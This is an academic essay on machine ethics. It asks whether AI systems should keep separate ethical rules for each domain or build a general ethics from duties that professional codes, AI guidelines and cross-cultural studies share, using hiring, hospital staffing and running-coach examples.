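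In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, rather than match the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. This is attractive because people who disagree about religion or politics may still agree on what a good tutor or tax adviser does. However, one of the roles they mention is general-purpose assistant, and the standards for that role would have to cover almost anything a user might ask. Negotiating them would be very similar to negotiating a general machine ethics.

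In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues point out that a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service representative, much as people behave differently with friends and at the office. In their theory, people act appropriately by doing what someone like them does in a situation like theirs, and communities maintain their standards by approving and disapproving of members' behavior.

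A second paper from 2025, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, questions the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. Leibo and colleagues think moral disagreement will last, so they want to manage it instead of ending it. They would fit a machine's behaviour to its context, let communities customise that behaviour, keep adapting it, and divide authority over it among many bodies.

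If they are right, domain ethics will stay separate permanently, whereas for Nallur the separation might be only a step towards something more general. The history of ethics seems to justify their scepticism about convergence, but that scepticism makes a community's cruel standards a harder problem for them than for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They could reply that other communities and institutions would object and put pressure on the community. That may be how such standards usually change, but until they do, a machine working inside the community would need some reason to side with the objectors.

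### Recognising the domain

Whatever the units are, a machine that keeps its rules separate has to do four things:

1. Recognise the domain from the request, the user and the setting.
2. Load the rules for that domain.
3. Choose an action that complies with them.
4. Refuse, or refer the case to a person, if no rules fit.

A language model usually does all of this implicitly. It has learned many domains' rules in training, alongside any written values its developer has given it, so users cannot look up which rules it has applied. This makes it hard to notice when the model has misread the domain. An answer that follows the wrong domain's rules may still be fluent, polite and correct by those rules.

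Misreading a remark can do serious harm, as in the case of the job applicant who mentions that she has stopped taking her insulin. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that her remark needs no response and that it should continue the screening under the hiring rules. If it does this and is wrong, she may become seriously ill. If it follows the health rules and is wrong, it has asked an unnecessary personal question. If the first mistake is 50 times as bad as the second, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 under the hiring rules and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the health rules, so the assistant should follow the health rules even though they probably don't apply.

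The calculation seems right, but the number 50 is in neither the medical code nor the hiring code. Choosing it requires comparing a harm that matters in one domain with a harm that matters in the other, and separate rules were supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

Nallur mentions a method from the philosopher William MacAskill that might avoid the comparison. It treats moral theories as voters and gives more votes to those that are more likely to be correct. If domains were given votes in this way, the hiring rules would get 90% and the health rules 10%. With only two options, the hiring rules would win however ill the applicant might become. Michael Anderson suggests in the 2021 interview that when time runs out, a machine can simply choose either of two duties that are almost equally strong. That is reasonable for such duties because neither choice is much worse than the other.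 But when two domains are equally likely to apply, a mistake about one can still be far more harmful than a mistake about the other.

A machine may correctly recognise that a task belongs to two domains. Nallur's example is an emergency vehicle that chooses a hospital and a route. A designer could let medical rules choose the hospital and driving rules choose the route. But the ambulance's speed matters to both domains, because driving faster helps the patient and endangers people on the road. The machine has to determine how much added risk to pedestrians is acceptable to save the patient a minute, and keeping the two sets of rules separate doesn't help it do this if they conflict.

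Users can also mislabel the domain. A manager who wants to know about applicants' illnesses could tell the assistant that the screening is a "wellness conversation" and that the health rules apply. If the assistant relied on that label, it would ask every applicant about medication and pass the answers to the manager. It would do better to consider who will receive the answers and how they will use them. An applicant can also mislead the assistant unintentionally, for instance by confiding in it because it gave her health advice the week before.

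Nobody could check every label, and often there is no need. It hardly matters if somebody gets help with a speech by falsely claiming that it is for a play. The assistant should ask for more evidence when a false label would do more harm, which again requires it to compare harms across domains.

A new domain presents the opposite problem, because there may be no correct label. Some companies offer programs that imitate dead relatives. Suppose a woman asks one imitating her father whether he was proud of her. A counsellor should not invent an answer, but an actor playing her father may, and the service resembles both counselling and theatre. A machine that looks for the closest match will probably find one, apply its rules and never reach the fourth step, unless it detects that the match is not close enough.

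Reaching the fourth step may not help much. Fabio Fossa, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, points out that developers could program machines to freeze whenever a situation called for moral evaluation, but the machines would then no longer be autonomous and would lose much of their appeal. His co-author Erica Neely adds that having a person intervene in every interaction would be impractical for a general-purpose machine, and perhaps undesirable. Nallur notes that waiting for people to decide could slow the rescue after a large accident. Refusing when no rules fit is therefore a sensible default for some machines but a dangerous one for others. If a library's assistant refuses to help with a will, the user loses an afternoon. A refusal does far more harm if someone describes a medical emergency in terms that the machine doesn't recognise.

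### Health records in a staffing decision

A request can also move information between two domains without clearly belonging to either. Suppose the hospital's assistant helps plan shifts and also has access to records from the hospital's clinic. A ward manager asks it which of two nurses should move to permanent nights, and tells it to use all the information it has. The clinic treats one of the nurses for epilepsy, and lack of sleep can trigger her seizures.

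Applying only one domain's rules works badly. Under the hiring rules, the assistant should not ask her about illness, but it already has the record and doesn't need to ask. Under the health rules, it should try to prevent her seizures, and the easiest way is to keep her off night shifts without consulting her.

Helen Nissenbaum designed her theory of contextual integrity for such cases. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that protecting privacy means making sure information moves in ways that fit the norms of the context in which people shared it, rather than keeping everything secret. Each norm specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. The table compares what the nurse accepted when she went to the clinic with what the manager has requested.

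| | Treatment | Staffing request |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nurse | Nurse |
| Sender | Nurse | Assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Ward manager |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and medication | Diagnosis and medication |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | On request, for planning shifts |

The subject and the type of information are the same, but everything else has changed. For Nissenbaum, this counts as a violation unless the change is well justified. She does not assume that established norms are always right, so the next step is to compare the old and new practices by asking whom each would harm, whether it is fair and respects people's autonomy, and how well it serves the purposes of the context.

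The argument for using the record is that a seizure on a night shift could injure the nurse or a patient in her care. But she told her doctor about her condition to get treatment, and the manager might remember it when considering her for promotion. If staff learned that the clinic's records affected their shifts, some would stop being frank with its doctors, which would defeat the clinic's purpose.

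The hospital can get most of the benefit by sending less information. The assistant could ask both nurses whether there is any reason they should not work nights. If the nurse with epilepsy wanted to explain her reason, she could talk to the hospital's occupational health doctor, who would tell the manager only that she should not work nights. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows something similar. Employers must keep employees' medical information in separate, confidential files, but they may tell supervisors about necessary work restrictions.

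The assistant must also be careful how it declines. If it chose the other nurse without explanation, it would not reveal the diagnosis, but it would still have used the record for staffing, and the manager might guess why. If it said it could not discuss one nurse's health and said nothing about the other's, it would reveal almost as much. It should tell the manager that it does not use clinic records for staffing, and say so even when both nurses are healthy.

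Contextual integrity gives better guidance in this case than either domain's rules because it covers the information that passes between the two domains. But it requires comparing old and new practices, and that comparison depends partly on harm, fairness and autonomy, which are not specific to medicine or staffing.

### Whether the selecting rule is itself a general ethics

If a machine needs a view about harm, fairness and autonomy to choose between domains, the rule it uses to choose seems to be a small general ethics. Adam Poulsen and his co-authors describe a simple example, Poulsen's design for an autonomous wheelchair. The wheelchair can let an impatient user steer and set the speed, but if the user is about to hit someone, it locks the controls and drives itself. This switch depends on a moral judgment that safety matters more than independence, even if the design could be described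 as two separate sets of rules, one for each. Poulsen says openly that safety should take priority. The assistant's decision about the insulin remark involves a similar judgment, but uses a number instead of a strict priority.

Defenders of separate rules can reply that a selecting rule may be only procedural. Courts already have such rules for cases that involve more than one country. If an Italian driver injures a French tourist in Italy and the tourist sues in France, the French court will normally apply Italian law. The judge only needs to know where the accident happened, not whether Italian law is better or what drivers owe to pedestrians. A machine could follow rules like "treat information according to the terms on which the person gave it" or "if two domains fit, ask the person affected". Utilitarians and followers of Kant could both accept these rules for their own reasons, which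 would make them another of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. Susan Anderson's idea of letting the public decide what driverless cars should do is procedural too.

This reply is right about a large share of cases, since most requests to the hospital assistant clearly belong to one domain and simple procedures would settle many of the rest. But the procedures are not entirely neutral. Asking the person affected which domain she is in gives weight to her consent, while asking the manager gives weight to the manager's authority. The hospital can hardly choose between these procedures without a view about what it owes its staff.

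The comparison with courts also supports the other side, because courts limit which foreign laws they will apply. A public policy exception lets them refuse a foreign rule that is plainly incompatible with the basic principles of their own legal system. A French court would not enforce a slavery contract even if another country's law allowed it. Judges rarely use the exception, and it doesn't cover most of the law, but nobody could derive its content from the procedure for choosing which country's law applies.

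A machine with separate domain ethics would need a similar exception for cases where following the selected rules would do serious harm, and a way to weigh a mistake in one domain against a mistake in another. Because there are only two additions, people with very different theories might agree on them. The additions would rarely change what the machine did. They would matter most when the applicant mentioned her insulin or the manager relabelled the screening, because neither domain's code was written to handle those cases.

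## What the ethics of different domains have in common

A machine that keeps its domains separate still has to compare harms across them, which would be easier if the domains already had some ethics in common. They can have this in common at three levels: the word, such as "confidentiality"; the duty, including who owes what to whom; and the priority of that duty when it conflicts with another. American therapists and lawyers share the word and the duty, since both must keep clients' secrets. But the duty's priority differs, because a therapist must often protect a person whom a client threatens, while most lawyers are allowed to do so but not required to.

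Researchers have studied the first level far more than the others, probably because counting words in documents is much easier than finding out what people do when two duties conflict.

### Five professional codes

Five American codes give a rough idea of what professions share: the American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics*, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, and the codes of the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Society of Professional Journalists and the Association for Computing Machinery. The table summarises their main rules on honesty, confidentiality and whose interests come first.

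| Profession | Honesty | Secrets | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Be honest in all professional dealings | Keep patients' confidences, within the law | The patient under treatment |
| Law | Make no false statements to courts or others | Keep clients' information, with listed exceptions | The client, subject to duties to the court |
| Engineering | Avoid deceptive acts | Keep clients' and employers' information unless the law or the code allows disclosure | The public's safety, health and welfare |
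| Journalism | Seek truth and report it | Keep promises to sources | The public |
| Computing | Be honest and trustworthy | Keep confidences, except evidence of wrongdoing | The public good |

Members of all five professions should also work within their competence or, for journalists, make sure that what they publish is accurate. They should avoid or disclose conflicts of interest and act against misconduct in their own profession. The five professions seem to share a core of duties, probably because people who depend on an expert can seldom check the expert's work, so almost any profession needs some rules against dishonesty, breaches of confidentiality and incompetence. People who take a machine's advice can seldom check it either, which is a reason to apply these duties to machines in any domain.

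Different professions' rules on conflicts of interest share a priority, which is to put the people the profession serves before a member's own gain. A doctor should not prescribe a drug because the manufacturer pays her, and a journalist should not praise a hotel because his stay was free. A machine has no income, but the company that runs it does, so a similar rule would stop the hospital assistant from sending patients to the hospital's own pharmacy when a cheaper one is just as good.

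Other duties belong to only one or two professions. Doctors should support access to medical care for everyone, lawyers must argue for one side, and journalists should stay independent of the people they write about. Respect for other people's choices is prominent in medicine and law, where a patient can refuse surgery and a client decides whether to settle a case. It has little place in engineering, because an engineer can't ask everyone who will cross a bridge how strong it should be.

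Honesty also varies more between professions than it appears to in the table. Lawyers mainly have to avoid false statements, and a lawyer who volunteered every damaging truth about her client would break the rules. Journalists have to look for truths that other people want to hide, and their code permits undercover methods when open ones will not get information vital to the public. The rule the five professions share is closer to "do not deceive the people who rely on you" than to "tell the truth".

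The domains differ most over whose interests come first. Both the doctors' principles and the engineers' code use the word "paramount", but doctors' paramount responsibility is to the patient they are treating, while engineers must treat the safety of the public as paramount. In 1990, the engineers' ethics board considered the case of an engineer whom a landlord's lawyer had hired as an expert witness in a lawsuit brought by tenants over the state of their building. The engineer found structural defects that the tenants didn't know about and that he thought put them in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he did. The board concluded that he should have told the tenants and the authorities.

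The American Bar Association's current rules allow the lawyer in such a case to reveal the danger to prevent reasonably certain death, but don't require him to. Both professions have a duty of confidentiality, with an exception when lives are at risk. But only engineers must reveal the danger, so the tenants' lives could depend on which profession's rules a machine followed.

Committees write these codes, so they may not match what members of a profession believe. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* (Christen, Ineichen and Tanner, 2014) compared people's views of the values in medicine with views of those in business and finance. It used literature reviews, interviews with experts and a small survey in Switzerland to list 14 important values for each domain. Eight values were on both lists, and two more pairs were close in meaning (honesty and transparency, and justice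 and fairness). Autonomy and care, which correspond to two of medicine's four principles, were not on the business list.

The researchers then asked 317 people to rate the medical values and 247 people to rate the business ones. Participants rated how moral each value is, meaning universally valid and a matter of right and wrong, and how much it concerns the community and cooperation. Respect, loyalty and responsibility were in the most moral group for both domains, but avoiding harm was in that group only for business. Christen and colleagues suggest that doctors learn to see some harm as justified because surgery and vaccination involve it.

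Most of the participants were students, and fewer than a third in either group had work experience in the domain. The shared word "loyalty" should also be interpreted carefully, because the examples that explained it to participants included being faithful to one's institution and not dismissing long-serving staff, while a patient would probably want a different kind of loyalty from her doctor.

More importantly, the ratings do not measure how much weight a value has in a conflict. Participants rated autonomy in medicine so low that it nearly fell into the same group as cost-effectiveness and reputation. Yet doctors normally have to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, however strongly they disagree. So a value can often take priority over others even if people don't consider it especially moral.

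### Guidelines for AI

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments, universities and other organisations, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The other six ranged from beneficence (41) to solidarity (6).

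*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the update with the largest sample, 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Each team member read a share of the documents and recorded their principles, and then one person reviewed all the results. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups. The most common groups were much the same as before, plus reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of the documents.

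These results depend heavily on which documents the researchers choose and how they group the words. Fairness appeared in 81% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues studied. According to Corrêa and colleagues, it appeared in 77% of the 21 documents in an earlier survey by Thilo Hagendorff and in all 36 in one by Jessica Fjeld and her team. The categories are also broad. Jobin and colleagues counted both a call for unbiased data and a call for a right to appeal as support for justice. One group in the 2023 survey combines personal autonomy, democratic values and national technological self-sufficiency. A guideline about a patient's right to refuse surgery and one about a government's plan to build its own chip factories could therefore be counted as agreeing, even though they have very little in common.

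Guidelines agree much less about duties. Corrêa and colleagues cite two documents on privacy that Fjeld's team compared. An Indian discussion paper calls for making people aware enough to consent effectively to the collection of their data, while a Chinese white paper describes AI as a way to obtain information beyond what people have agreed to provide. Both would count as guidelines that mention privacy, but a machine could not follow both. Guidelines also disagree about who is accountable for a system. Most name its developers, but some include its users and even the algorithm.

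Jobin and colleagues conclude that the guidelines leave it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. For example, fairness and privacy may conflict because developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but giving people more control over their data may make it harder to collect.

They do infer one priority from their results, which is that the AI community puts preventing harm first, because the guidelines refer to avoiding harm about one and a half times as often as to doing good. This would support Ross, who thought the duty not to injure people was generally the stronger one. But how often people mention a duty is poor evidence of how much weight they give it. Cabin crew, for example, talk more about seat belts than about the destination, even though reaching the destination is the purpose of the flight. To learn which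 duty is stronger, we would need to know what the organisations would do with a system that helps many people and injures a few. The 2023 survey can't be used to compare the two duties because it puts doing good and avoiding harm in the same group.

A more basic problem with using these surveys as evidence about domains is that most of the guidelines are about one technology wherever people use it. Only a few of the 84 come from a particular domain, such as radiology, driving or the courts. Agreement about AI between a software company and a government therefore doesn't show that the ethics of medicine and driving have principles in common. Corrêa and colleagues even list truthfulness, a duty in all five professional codes, among the principles that appear least often in AI guidelines. About two thirds of their documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots that could answer almost any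 question became common, so later guidelines may give truthfulness more attention.

### Medicine's principles in AI

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) used the four principles of biomedical ethics as the basis for an ethics of AI. They compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice covered most of them. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls restated the five principles in a shorter paper in 2019.

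The addition makes sense because the other four principles depend on it. Nobody can judge whether a system helps or harms people without knowing what it does. People also need to know how a machine would decide before they can sensibly choose to let it decide for them. And if it treats somebody unjustly, someone has to be held responsible. Doctors have long had to explain themselves to patients, but they can usually give some reason for recommending a drug. When an AI system recommends one, its developers may not know why.

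Fitting 47 principles under four headings is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the headings are so broad. Autonomy also means different things in medicine and AI. In medicine it mostly concerns a patient's choice of treatment, while for Floridi and Cowls it concerns people's power to choose which decisions to hand over to machines and to take those decisions back. Both are worth protecting, but a hospital could protect either one without the other. For example, it could always ask for consent to surgery but give patients no say in whether a machine or a doctor reads their scans.

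The framework also does not independently confirm the larger surveys, because the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted include the framework itself and all six of its sources.

Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), doubts that principles will work as well for AI as they have for medicine. He argues in part that software developers, unlike doctors, have no common aim or professional history and no licensing system to hold them to account. Developers also answer mainly to their employers, whose interests may conflict with those of users, whereas doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Medicine also turns principles into decisions through tested methods, such as ethics committees and reviews of research, while AI development has few methods known to work.

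If Mittelstadt is right, the same four principles give doctors more guidance than developers. A doctor who hears "beneficence" can connect it with her training, past cases and the rules of her hospital. A developer may have nothing comparable to draw on, so two companies can both endorse the word and build very different systems. He therefore thinks that agreement on principles hides deep political and moral disagreement. Zuber and colleagues, who build on his argument, add that developers have no established way of learning how to apply moral knowledge in their work.

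Legislation could provide some of the missing accountability. According to Corrêa and colleagues, 98% of the documents they examined propose guidelines without legal force. A law seems less likely to give all developers a common aim, since they make everything from games to weapons.

Mittelstadt's argument is about the people who build AI, though, and it applies to some machines more than others. A system that only reads X-rays works within medicine, so its designers can borrow medicine's aims, cases and methods, and doctors can tell them when it goes wrong. A general-purpose assistant is more like the profession that built it, because it works for people with many different aims. The shared words would need much more specific definitions before anyone could use them to settle a hard case for such an assistant.

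### Values in 60 societies, and in 256

If people everywhere share some values, their professions might share them too. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether seven kinds of behaviour are considered morally good across cultures: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They chose these because they regard morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, suggests that each behaviour helps solve one of those problems.

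The researchers picked 60 societies, meant to represent humanity as a whole, from a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions. The archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each society. From this material they collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality, and two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two thought relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate overall, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.14 for dividing resources. The three then settled their differences by discussion.

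Of the 962 judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

This is good evidence that no society in the sample condemns any of the seven values in general, but weaker evidence that every society holds all of them. The researchers found respect for property in 90% of the societies, bravery in 53% and dividing disputed resources in only 15%. On average they found between four and five of the seven in each society. They think the records partly explain the missing values, because they tended to find more of the values in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

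Some of this agreement is only about words. The coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign that a society approved of it. Curry and colleagues also note that societies differed widely over who could own what, including whether people could own other people. A slaveholding society and one that has abolished slavery might both score positively for respecting property, but their agreement would not help a machine decide what to do with a runaway slave.

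In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation. For example, people everywhere seem to care about how others treat the dead, and he suspects that anyone who punched a stranger would be blamed for it in any community. The paper's list leaves out hitting people, which matters here because avoiding harm is one of medicine's four principles. The researchers also left honesty for later work, so the list lacks two of the most plausible candidates for a core that all domains share.

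*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the study to 256 societies by using a computer to search the same archive for moral words. It again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with only minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The results also matched the earlier hand coding. The first result is therefore less likely to have depended on the choice of 60 societies or on the people who read the paragraphs. But a word search mainly shows that people talk about loyalty, and it gives much less evidence of what they think loyalty requires.

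### Why the ranking stays open

A society can value two things and still have to choose between them. Suppose a man learns that his brother has robbed the village store. One society expects him to hide his brother, and another expects him to turn his brother in. Both societies value helping family, helping the group and respecting property, so they would count as agreeing on all three in the study, even though they disagree about what the man should do.

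Curry and colleagues say they could not measure how strongly societies held these values or how they resolved conflicts between them. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that societies also seemed to differ on whether revenge came before group unity. Apart from the Chuuk case, the researchers found only 18 examples of conflict between the values, nine of them between family and group.

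Everybody holds the same seven values, but those values can be ranked in 5,040 ways. A machine could act without a ranking when all the values favoured the same action. If each value were equally likely to favour either of two actions, independently of the others, two values would agree half the time, but all seven would agree in only 1 choice out of 64. Real choices are usually easier because most involve only one or two of the values, but people need little help from ethics when all the relevant values agree.

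Agreement across cultures is also different from agreement across domains. The same society may praise a father for getting his son a place on his fishing boat and condemn a judge for getting his son acquitted. An anthropologist would correctly record that this society values helping family, but a machine that learned only this would act corruptly as a judge. Much of professional ethics limits the values in the study. Conflict-of-interest rules restrict what people may do for their families, and the engineer in the lawsuit should have disobeyed the lawyer who hired him. Surgeons in two distant countries may well agree with each other about consent more than they agree with journalists or soldiers in their own countries.

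The evidence therefore easily supports the first level and partly supports the second. Different professions share some duties, such as not deceiving the people who rely on them and keeping most of their confidences. At the third level, the only good candidate so far for a shared priority is the rule that professionals should put the people they serve before their own gain. There may be only one candidate partly because so few studies have looked for shared priorities. A better study would put the same conflict to people from many professions, as the engineers' board did with one, and ask what each would have to do.

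### Abstraction or foundation

The ethics of different domains might share a large common core without being derived from it. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Michael Walzer describes watching television pictures of a 1989 march in Prague, where people carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the signs meant and felt that he could have joined the march. The marchers wanted leaders who did not lie to them, an end to arbitrary arrests, and laws that applied equally to everyone. Walzer could support these demands without knowing much about Czechoslovakia. But he did not think that this agreement gave him a shared theory of justice from which he could tell the Czechs how to organise their health service or their schools.

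Walzer calls the morality he shared with the marchers thin, and the full morality of a particular society thick. He thinks people learn morality in its thick form, as part of a whole way of life, and notice the thin part only on special occasions, when strangers find that they are angry about the same thing. In his view, people abstract the thin morality from thick ones that overlap, rather than starting with it and adding to it.

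Beauchamp and Childress hold nearly the opposite view, that professions make a common morality more specific. Counting shared values cannot show which view is right, because the ethics of medicine and law would overlap whether they came from a common morality or developed separately among people with similar needs.

The difference matters when a machine enters a new domain. If the shared duties are a foundation, the machine may be able to work out at least part of that domain's ethics by adding the relevant facts. If they are an abstraction, they leave out the detail that made each profession's rules usable. The machine could still object to the equivalent of an arbitrary arrest, such as a company cancelling people's accounts without giving a reason. But the thin morality would not determine which of two patients should get the last bed, so the machine would have to learn that from people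 who understand the bed's purpose.

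## Building a general machine ethics from what is shared

A machine that enters a new domain could start from the duties that other domains share and correct them as it learns how the new one differs. Suppose a company builds a program that coaches amateur runners, and nobody has written ethical rules for it. A runner with a partly healed stress fracture asks for a training plan for a marathon that is eight weeks away. The program can write the plan or refuse. Doctors, carers and the designers of driverless cars all have rules about when to stop people from harming themselves, but none of those rules specifically cover marathon training.

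Getting from the shared duties to a decision about the runner would take four steps:

1. Match features across domains, so that the same harm or loss of freedom has the same name everywhere.
2. Estimate the weight of each duty in each domain, and find out which duties keep roughly the same weight.
3. Use those weights as defaults in the new domain.
4. Revise the defaults as experts in the new domain give verdicts on cases.

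### Matching the features

Nobody could match features across domains if every domain kept producing new ones. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said the set of ethically relevant features was probably "not infinite". He gave no evidence, though he pointed out that a utilitarian might accept only one feature, net good. He prefers a longer list because finer distinctions make it easier to explain a decision.

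A finite list could still have thousands of entries. Its length could be estimated by adding domains one at a time and counting the new features each one needs. MedEthEx needed three duties. GenEth's driving principle has five, and two of them, preventing harm and respecting autonomy, have obvious medical counterparts. Staying in lane has no such counterpart, but it matters mostly because leaving the lane endangers people and may break the law. An ethicist could therefore replace it with preventing harm and obeying the law, which also apply to doctors. Anderson would probably be right if the tenth domain needed hardly any new features, but if it needed five, a machine in an eleventh domain would probably be missing something important.

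The car would still have to detect its lane, because detecting a lane is much easier than estimating danger. A general machine therefore needs two levels of description, one for what it can observe in a domain and one for what matters morally.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used two levels like this. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. The researchers took the website's twenty kinds of character, such as an old man or a female doctor, and described them by more abstract features, such as old, female and doctor. They compared two simple models of people's choices, and the one that used these features made better predictions than the one that gave each character a separate value. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers chose the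 features themselves, and every case was about a car with failed brakes. Recognising what a driver's autonomy has in common with a patient's is much harder than noticing that two characters are both old.

### Drawing each domain's weights from a shared distribution

Once the features match, somebody has to estimate how much each one counts. In Kim and colleagues' model, each person has a weight for each feature. An outcome's utility is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If *U* is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, the probability that the person chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)). When *U* = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either.

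The model also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights:

*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s list of weights and *w*ᵍ is the average list for the group. Σᵍ records how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. For example, a culture that cares especially about infants probably also cares about pregnant women. The groups were countries, cultures or regions, and one illustration used 99 people from Denmark.

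This structure helps when there is little information about each person. The researchers used people's first eight answers to predict their last five. Their predictions improved as they included more people, because everybody's answers helped them estimate the group's average. A model that treated each person separately did not improve.

The variable *i* can also stand for a domain instead of a person, with all domains as the group. The same formula then describes how a machine could use what it has learned about medicine and driving to guess the weights for coaching runners. Kim and colleagues did not apply the formula to domains, and doing so is a considerable extension because domains might resemble each other much less than Danes do.

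The weights in the table below are invented to show how it would work.

| Duty | Medicine | Driving | Elder care | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Respecting autonomy | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The weight for preventing harm transfers better because it varies less across domains, but the average weight is still the best first guess for both duties. Suppose refusing to write the runner's plan scores 1 point higher than writing it on preventing harm and 1 point lower on autonomy. Then *U* for refusing is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model predicts a 62% chance that an expert on coaching would favour refusal.

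The table shows that this recommendation is weak mainly because the weight of autonomy in coaching is uncertain. If the true weight of preventing harm were one standard deviation lower, at 1.6, refusing would still come out slightly ahead. But if the true weight of autonomy were one standard deviation higher, at 2.5, as it is in medicine, the program should write the plan. A stable weight for one duty therefore cannot settle a conflict by itself, because the answer also depends on the weight of the opposing duty. We can at least use the model to identify what to ask coaches, which is how far they let runners take risks with their own bodies.

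The program can then revise its defaults. Suppose the first few verdicts from coaches, on their own, give both duties a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. If the averages and standard deviations in the table hold for domains in general, Bayes' theorem raises the weight of preventing harm only from 2.0 to 2.14 but raises the weight of autonomy from 1.5 to 2.25. Autonomy now slightly outweighs preventing harm, so the program should write the plan. The same evidence changes the weight of autonomy much more because the earlier domains agreed about harm but disagreed about autonomy, which seems a sensible way for a default to work.

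Three domains are far too few for this, however. A standard 95% prediction interval for the weight in a fourth domain would run from about 0 to 4 for preventing harm and from −3.5 to 6.5 for autonomy, which excludes almost nothing. If twenty domains had the same averages and spread, the intervals would narrow to between 1.1 and 2.9 for harm and between −0.6 and 3.6 for autonomy. If the weight of autonomy really varies that much across domains, adding more domains would never make its interval very narrow.

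The weights are also hard to compare across domains because they depend on the units in which each domain scores its features, as with the pooled cases from driving and medicine, and on how consistent its experts are. If experts in one domain disagree with each other more, the model assigns lower weights to all of that domain's duties, even if the experts on average consider them just as important. Adding up weighted duties may also be too simple a rule, since no sensible weights could fit even MedEthEx's first four cases. A version that learned GenEth's lower bounds instead of weights would avoid this problem, but it would need more cases.

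### Letting rules from different domains argue

Another approach keeps each domain's rules as they are and works out which conclusions survive when the rules conflict. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind for a machine's stakeholders, such as its manufacturer, its users and the law. The system is designed to avoid settling conflicts by majority vote or always putting one party above the others.

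Jiminy builds arguments from each party's norms and the facts of the case. Arguments attack each other when their conclusions are incompatible. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of them defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members. If two acceptable sets support incompatible duties, the machine has a dilemma.

In the main example, a smart speaker in Norway picks up information about a danger that could kill many people. Its users want it to protect their privacy but also report grave threats. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission in such an emergency. The device must comply with the law, and firms doing business in Norway must follow the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Jiminy can work through up to four stages and can stop when the dilemma disappears.

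| What Jiminy considers | What the speaker could do |
|---|---|
| Each party's arguments separately | Comply with the law, protect privacy, or collect data without permission |
| All the arguments together | Collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| New arguments that combine norms from different parties | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat, or collect data and report it, or follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
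| Rules about which party takes priority | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

Combining norms made this dilemma worse. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law's norms apply the GDPR requirement to companies that do business there. Together, these norms create a duty that neither party's norms create alone, and this duty conflicts with collecting data. In a variant where the law instead permits such companies not to protect privacy, combining the norms in the same way resolves the dilemma without any priority rules.

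Another extension would be to treat domains as the parties, which might work well when one domain has knowledge that another lacks. Suppose the medical rules classify a diabetic who has stopped taking insulin as in danger, and the hiring rules require an interviewer to stop if an applicant is in danger. An argument that uses both sets of rules would lead the hospital assistant to stop the screening. Neither set would do so alone, because the hiring rules do not mention insulin and the medical rules do not mention interviews.

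Domains are also easy to add or remove. In a short summary of their work, Liao and colleagues give this as a reason for resolving conflicts while the machine runs rather than all beforehand, since its stakeholders may change during its lifetime. Explicit arguments also let the system explain its recommendations, as the Andersons' care robot can.

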